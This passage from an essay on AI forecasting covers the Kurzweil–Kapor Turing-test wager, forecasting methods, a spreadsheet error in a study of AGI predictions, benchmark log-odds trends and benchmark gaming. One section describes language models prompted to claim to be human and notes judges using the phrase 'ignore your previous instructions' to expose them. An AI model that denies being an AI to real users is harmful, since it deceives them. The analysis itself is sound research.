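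The last row of the table suggests that the 85% may also be too high. A median of May 2029 implies only slightly more than a 50% chance by the end of that year, which is close to Manifold's figures. That question's test (Metaculus, 2022) is similar to the wager's but requires well-informed judges. For both Metaculus forecasts to be right, the wager's committee would have to choose much less demanding judges, and Kapor has a say in that choice.

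Manifold's *AGI When?*, which concerns any high-quality Turing test, had a headline date of 2046 in May 2026. The headline is an average, not a median, so very late years can make it much later. When it stood at 2031, one trader noted that the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%. But an average of 2046 suggests that a pass by 2029 is unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with Manifold's other markets. All these forecasts predate the results from Finland, which should raise the probability of a pass by 2029 a little.

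### How a capable machine could still fail

Companies generally train their language models to say that they are AI, but the wager requires a computer to deny being one through six hours of conversation in each trial. One Manifold trader thought nobody would ever train an AI to lie to that extent, and that this "pretty much guarantees" Kurzweil will lose. The experiments suggest that this is a small obstacle. Jones and Bergen needed only written instructions to make ordinary commercial models pose as people. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions, which included saying it was human if anyone asked. If the companies objected, Kurzweil could use a model with public weights, such as LLaMa, which anyone can retrain.

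The Finnish test also weakens Bergen's point that models need people to tell them how to seem human. The model wrote itself sensible instructions, which were to keep replies short, hesitate a little, forget some details, use a little sarcasm, and avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement.

A more serious danger is a mistake that no person would make. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges tried this, but a prepared judge with two hours certainly would. Length also makes rare mistakes more likely to appear. In the 15-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages, 11 of them from the machine. At that pace, a two-hour interview would include 88 replies. Suppose that each reply has a 1% chance of giving the machine away:

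- Over 11 replies, the chance of no mistake is 0.99¹¹, or about 90%.
- Over 88 replies, it is 0.99⁸⁸, or about 41%.

A model could therefore do very well in every published test and still usually fail the wager's test. But the human foils will sometimes say strange things, especially after several hours at a keyboard, and judges may excuse similar remarks from a machine.

The machine must also avoid showing more knowledge than a person would have. Turing recognized this in 1950, and in his paper's sample conversation the player takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong. Jones and Bergen found that judges were unusually accurate when they chose a candidate as human for not knowing something. A model that discusses Finnish tax law, organic chemistry and medieval Korea in one conversation reveals that it is a machine, however good its answers are. This looks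 easier to fix than odd mistakes, since the models that passed already displayed less knowledge than they had. But a model playing an ordinary person for two hours must keep track of what that person would know.

Turing accepted that a machine might think and still fail his test if its thinking was too unlike a person's. One trader on *AGI When?* had heard the argument that a Kapor win would violate the spirit of the bet if the AI failed because it was too obviously clever. The trader disagreed, and the documents from 2002 support the trader's view. Kapor wrote about how hard it would be to impersonate a person, and Kurzweil accepted that a machine would have to do more than match human intelligence to pass.

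Finally, someone has to hold the test. Kurzweil, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before 2029, but a committee member who does so must find the money. The foundation does not have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Traders on *AGI When?* knew of no session being planned.

The test should be affordable. One trial takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the foils', so three trials take 126 hours. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $12,600, which is less than the stake, though organising the test would add to that. But Kurzweil has little reason to pay for an early attempt while models are still improving, and waiting until 2029 leaves little time for a second try. Either man could also concede without a test. If no test takes place and nobody concedes, the rules make Kapor the winner, whatever machines can do by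 then.

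## Which forecasting methods did better, and how the record can mislead

The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts for the Kurzweil–Kapor wager differ by 30 percentage points. The earlier cases offer some guidance on which to trust, though no method did best in all of them.

| Method | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Chess, where Levy's graph missed by three years; Go, where a line drawn in 2012 pointed to 2015–2017 | Waymo's weekly rides, where the line ran too fast; MATH in 2022, which had almost no history to extend |
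| Expert judgement | The 1989 chess poll; the overall pace of the 2016 survey's milestones up to 2023 | Go in 2014; radiology; the Putnam contest and famous open problems |
| Superforecasters | Closer than experts on hydrogen prices and probably on driverless taxis | MATH, MMLU and Olympiad gold |
| Markets and pooled forecasts | MATH and MMLU a year ahead, in 2023 | Gold for an open-source AI, where the median moved 13 years in three; FrontierMath in 2025, 25 points too high |

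Trend extrapolation did best where people had measured the same thing for years and progress came from many small improvements. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call such progress "grind" and contrast it with "insight", a new idea that nobody can schedule. Progress in chess was mostly grind, while Go needed new ideas twice. Armstrong and Sotala gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven, as an example of something whose date is very hard to predict. Forecasters' estimates were still off by about nine years a week before Alpöge announced his proof with Claude in November 2026.

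Experts did best on narrow questions with near deadlines. Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research that links good expert judgement to repeated tasks and quick feedback. Someone who forecasts next year's MATH score learns the result within a year, but nobody who forecasts human-level AI has had any feedback. In a follow-up study of five famous predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that explicit models beat experts' unaided judgement. Levy's graph, for instance, came much closer on the chess championship than his personal answer did.

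*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports limited evidence that superforecasters' skill at short-term questions about politics and economics extends to technical subjects. Their habit of expecting little change led them to underestimate progress in language models.

Prediction markets react quickly to news, which makes them look accurate close to a deadline. On distant questions, traders have little reason to correct a price, as happens on Manifold. Another problem, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, is that forecasting sites have to turn a vague idea like AGI into something a judge can check, which usually makes the target easier to reach and the predicted date earlier.

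### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala are also the main source for the claim that people always expect human-level AI in about twenty years. They used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, so the paper concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. It also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12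 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. The entry "Expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons as well as non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who did give reasons counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Brooks and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find it because the data were public.

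Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of cases, other AI researchers in 27%, and people who were neither researchers nor futurists in 13%. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions and no duplicates. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The two groups had only 13 and 16 people, and both dates are still ahead, so nobody can say which group was more accurate.

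The pattern of researchers always predicting AI in twenty years is weak, and surveys fit it poorly. If the pattern held, the expected wait would stay the same and the predicted date would move later with each survey. The 170 experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave a median date of 2040, more than 25 years ahead. In ESPAI, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

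*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research institute RAND published in 2026, still quotes the mistaken finding that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, even though that finding had been corrected. Language models drafted most of the review and its human authors checked the citations, but comparing a quotation with the original paper would not reveal a correction published elsewhere four years later.

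### Why benchmark scores seem to jump

A benchmark score can seem to take off suddenly even when a model is improving steadily. A test usually has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. If a model improves at a constant rate, its score therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly on the easy questions, quickly on the medium ones and slowly again on the hardest.

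Forecasters can straighten the curve by converting the score to odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, and taking the logarithm. If p is the share of correct answers, the log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

If L starts at L₀ and rises by a constant amount b each year, the score after t years is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L₀ + bt)))

In the invented example below, L rises by about 1.01 a year, which multiplies the odds by 2.76. The last column gives values on a straight line through the scores for years 0 and 2.

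| Year | Log-odds | Score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.89 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | −2.88 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | −1.86 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | −0.85 | 30% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 54% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 77% | 31% |
| 6 | 2.20 | 90% | 36% |

The straight line reaches 90% in year 15, nine years late. A forecaster who extended the log-odds instead would have correctly predicted year 6.

Real benchmark scores follow an S-curve less neatly. The crowd in Steinhardt's contest avoided the straight-line mistake on MATH. Its forecasts of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% rise by 0.5 to 0.9 in log-odds from one deadline to the next, which is close to a steady S-curve. But the actual score rose by 2.6 in log-odds in the first year, because Minerva used techniques that changed the slope. Extending the new slope would have given a forecast of 93% for 2023, when the result was 69.6%.

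The method also fails when there is too little data. On a 50-question test, one lucky answer raises a score from 2% to 4%, which moves the log-odds by 0.7, or about eight months of progress in the table. Errors in the official answers cause a separate problem. If a tenth of them are wrong, a perfect model scores only about 90%, while the forecast keeps rising towards 100%.

All-or-nothing marking can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. A 2023 study by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, cited in the RAND review, found that many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly improved smoothly when marking gave partial credit.

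### Unresolved-question bias in numbers

To see how much it matters that a distant forecast can prove too slow long before it can prove too fast, imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave dates for ten milestones at the end of 2016. The medians are four years apart, from the end of 2018 to the end of 2054. If the median is m years away, suppose the forecaster's chance of arrival within t years is

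1 − 2^(−t/m)

This gives a 50% chance of arrival by the median date and a long tail of later dates. Because the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the milestones arrive with these probabilities. The table shows the chance that each milestone has been judged early or late by the end of 2026 under the one-fifth rule.

| Median date | Already early | Already late |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 43% | 44% |
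| 2022 | 43% | 44% |
| 2026 | 43% | 0% |
| 2030 | 39% | 0% |
| 2034 | 32% | 0% |
| 2038 | 27% | 0% |
| 2042 | 23% | 0% |
| 2046 | 21% | 0% |
| 2050 | 18% | 0% |
| 2054 | 17% | 0% |
| **Expected number** | **3.0** | **0.9** |

Once there has been time to judge every milestone, the numbers judged early and late will be almost equal, at about 4.3 and 4.4. In 2026, however, early arrivals outnumber late ones by more than three to one, so an observer would conclude that the forecaster had predicted much slower progress than actually occurred. The imbalance is smaller for a forecaster who gives narrower ranges.

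A simple remedy is to add up the probabilities that each milestone would arrive by the date of the check and compare the total with the number that did. This forecaster expected 3.9 arrivals by the end of 2026, so four would be no surprise, but eight would be. Levermore checked the overall pace of the 2016 survey's milestones this way.

The same formula can be used to compare two of the largest errors in ESPAI. In 2016 the median forecast put the Putnam contest 34 years away, which by the formula implies an 18% chance of arrival within nine and a half years. In December 2024 the median for solving a famous open problem was about 30 years away, which implies only a 4% chance of arrival by September 2026. The respondents' own curves will have differed somewhat, but the Navier–Stokes proof was clearly the bigger surprise.

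### Which forecasts people make and remember

People who expect AI soon are more likely to announce their forecasts. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), it also guessed that a group's median forecast could be around two decades earlier because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

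Cautious forecasts get lost more easily. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said never. The organisers did not publish the answers, and Müller and Bostrom had to ask them for the data. Similarly, the original collection behind Armstrong and Sotala's study counted a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists as a single prediction.

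Since 2021, the choice of questions has probably affected the record more than memory has. Most contests use questions about benchmarks in language, programming and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest, while Brooks asked mainly about robots and cars. Benchmark forecasts can also be too low by much more than they can be too high, because the best score so far can only rise. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but up to 87 points too low.

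### Targets that laboratories aim at

A company that wants publicity will work on the milestones people are watching, so famous milestones tend to arrive before obscure ones, such as beating people at Angry Birds, that are similarly difficult. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. The RAND review quotes Gordon Moore, who predicted the steady shrinking of computer chips, as calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company feared falling behind it.

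Developers who aim at a test can also raise a model's score without improving the ability behind it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions and found that GPT-4 could guess the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard after tuning it for conversation, and this version differed from the one it released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this.

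These examples justify some doubt about a difference of a few points on a benchmark, but they can't account for a gold-medal score on new Olympiad problems or for a proof, checked line by line by a computer, that settles an open problem.

### One surprise, many misses

Several wrong forecasts may have a single cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that language models will improve very fast. Each of five milestones has an 80% chance of arriving early if they do and a 5% chance if they don't, so each has a 20% chance overall.

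If the five milestones were independent, the chance of all five arriving early would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. But they are not independent, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 15. The five misses together are only a little more surprising than the very fast improvement of language models by itself.

This weakens one of the RAND review's main arguments, that the move towards earlier AGI dates is a robust signal because surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved the same way. The people behind all three were watching the same few systems being released. The review does acknowledge that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors similar.

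### The measurements behind the forecasts

Shared evidence is also a central concern of *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public data that forecasters use. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from trends, found that the data could not support such forecasts, and examined the data instead. The percentages describe only the 62 AI systems that Costa selected for the audit, not the whole field.

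Many forecasts assume that more computing power in training produces more capable systems. To test this, a forecaster needs measures of training compute and capability for the same system. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon at 50% success. Companies with closed models mostly don't disclose their compute, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR result.

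METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit, or 73%. Sixteen sources contributed, but Costa calculates that this concentration makes them equivalent to only 1.85 equally weighted sources. The AI Futures Project calls METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. That may be right, but any flaw in METR's tasks would affect many forecasts at once.

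Changes to a test can also distort a trend. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its time-horizon test. When the time horizon doubled on the old version, it typically grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Anyone who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake the effect of the new test for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to estimate the adjustment precisely, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would require 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions of a test.

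The scale used for scores also matters. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, MMLU-Pro looks like a uniformly harder MMLU, but in percentages the gaps between systems are about 30% wider on MMLU-Pro. Costa considers log-odds a natural choice for scores that run from 0% to 100%, but not the only correct one.

Costa recommends publishing six things with any dated forecast:

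1. exactly what it predicts, and for which systems;
2. the version of the benchmark, and how its scores connect to earlier versions;
3. the model, tools, marking method and computing budget;
4. the systems for which both the cause and the result are known, and how the forecast handles missing data;
5. how far the sources depend on one another;
6. a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the method against later results.

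Someone answering an interview question would struggle to cover this whole list, but even the first item would have helped with Amodei's forecast about code.

The RAND review, aimed more at governments, rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. It recommends preparing for a range of scenarios instead of a single year, and deciding in advance which developments would prompt officials to reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks. It also calls for independent tests of influential forecasting models, continuous evaluation of AI systems by people outside the companies that build them, and better tracking of how much AI research AI itself does. For forecasters, its most useful proposal is frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would show whose methods work early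 enough for the results to be useful.

### How much of the excess survives

Forecasts with a fixed deadline are the best test of whether milestones since 2021 really arrived early more often than late, because these forecasts can prove too slow or too fast by their deadline. Most of the large misses on language models and mathematics were still underestimates, including those for MATH and MMLU in Steinhardt's first round, all four AI results in the XPT, and company revenue in 2025. There were fewer overestimates, though forecasters were too optimistic about fixing software bugs in 2025, and the small Metaculus group was far too optimistic about FrontierMath. Todd's conclusion that almost everyone expected too little therefore holds up for these subjects.

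The missed forecasts reflect a much smaller number of separate surprises, perhaps two. The first was the jump in 2022 and 2023, when models learned to work through problems in steps, and the second was the later advance that led from Olympiad gold to proofs of famous problems. Two surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence here than two lost coin tosses would be, because forecasters gave these outcomes low odds. Superforecasters gave the XPT results less than a 10% chance on average, and LEAP's median expert gave 10% to AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. If two unrelated events each have a 10% chance, both should happen only one time in a hundred. That is too unlikely to put down to luck, although it is far weaker evidence than the long list of failed forecasts suggests.

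The pattern in mathematics also doesn't extend to AI as a whole. Driverless car milestones mostly came later than forecast, forecasts about household robots have been too early in some cases and too late in others, and employment has so far changed about as little as experts expected. A forecaster who moved every date earlier because of what happened in mathematics would have done worse on Waymo's weekly rides, where even extending the past trend gave too high a number.
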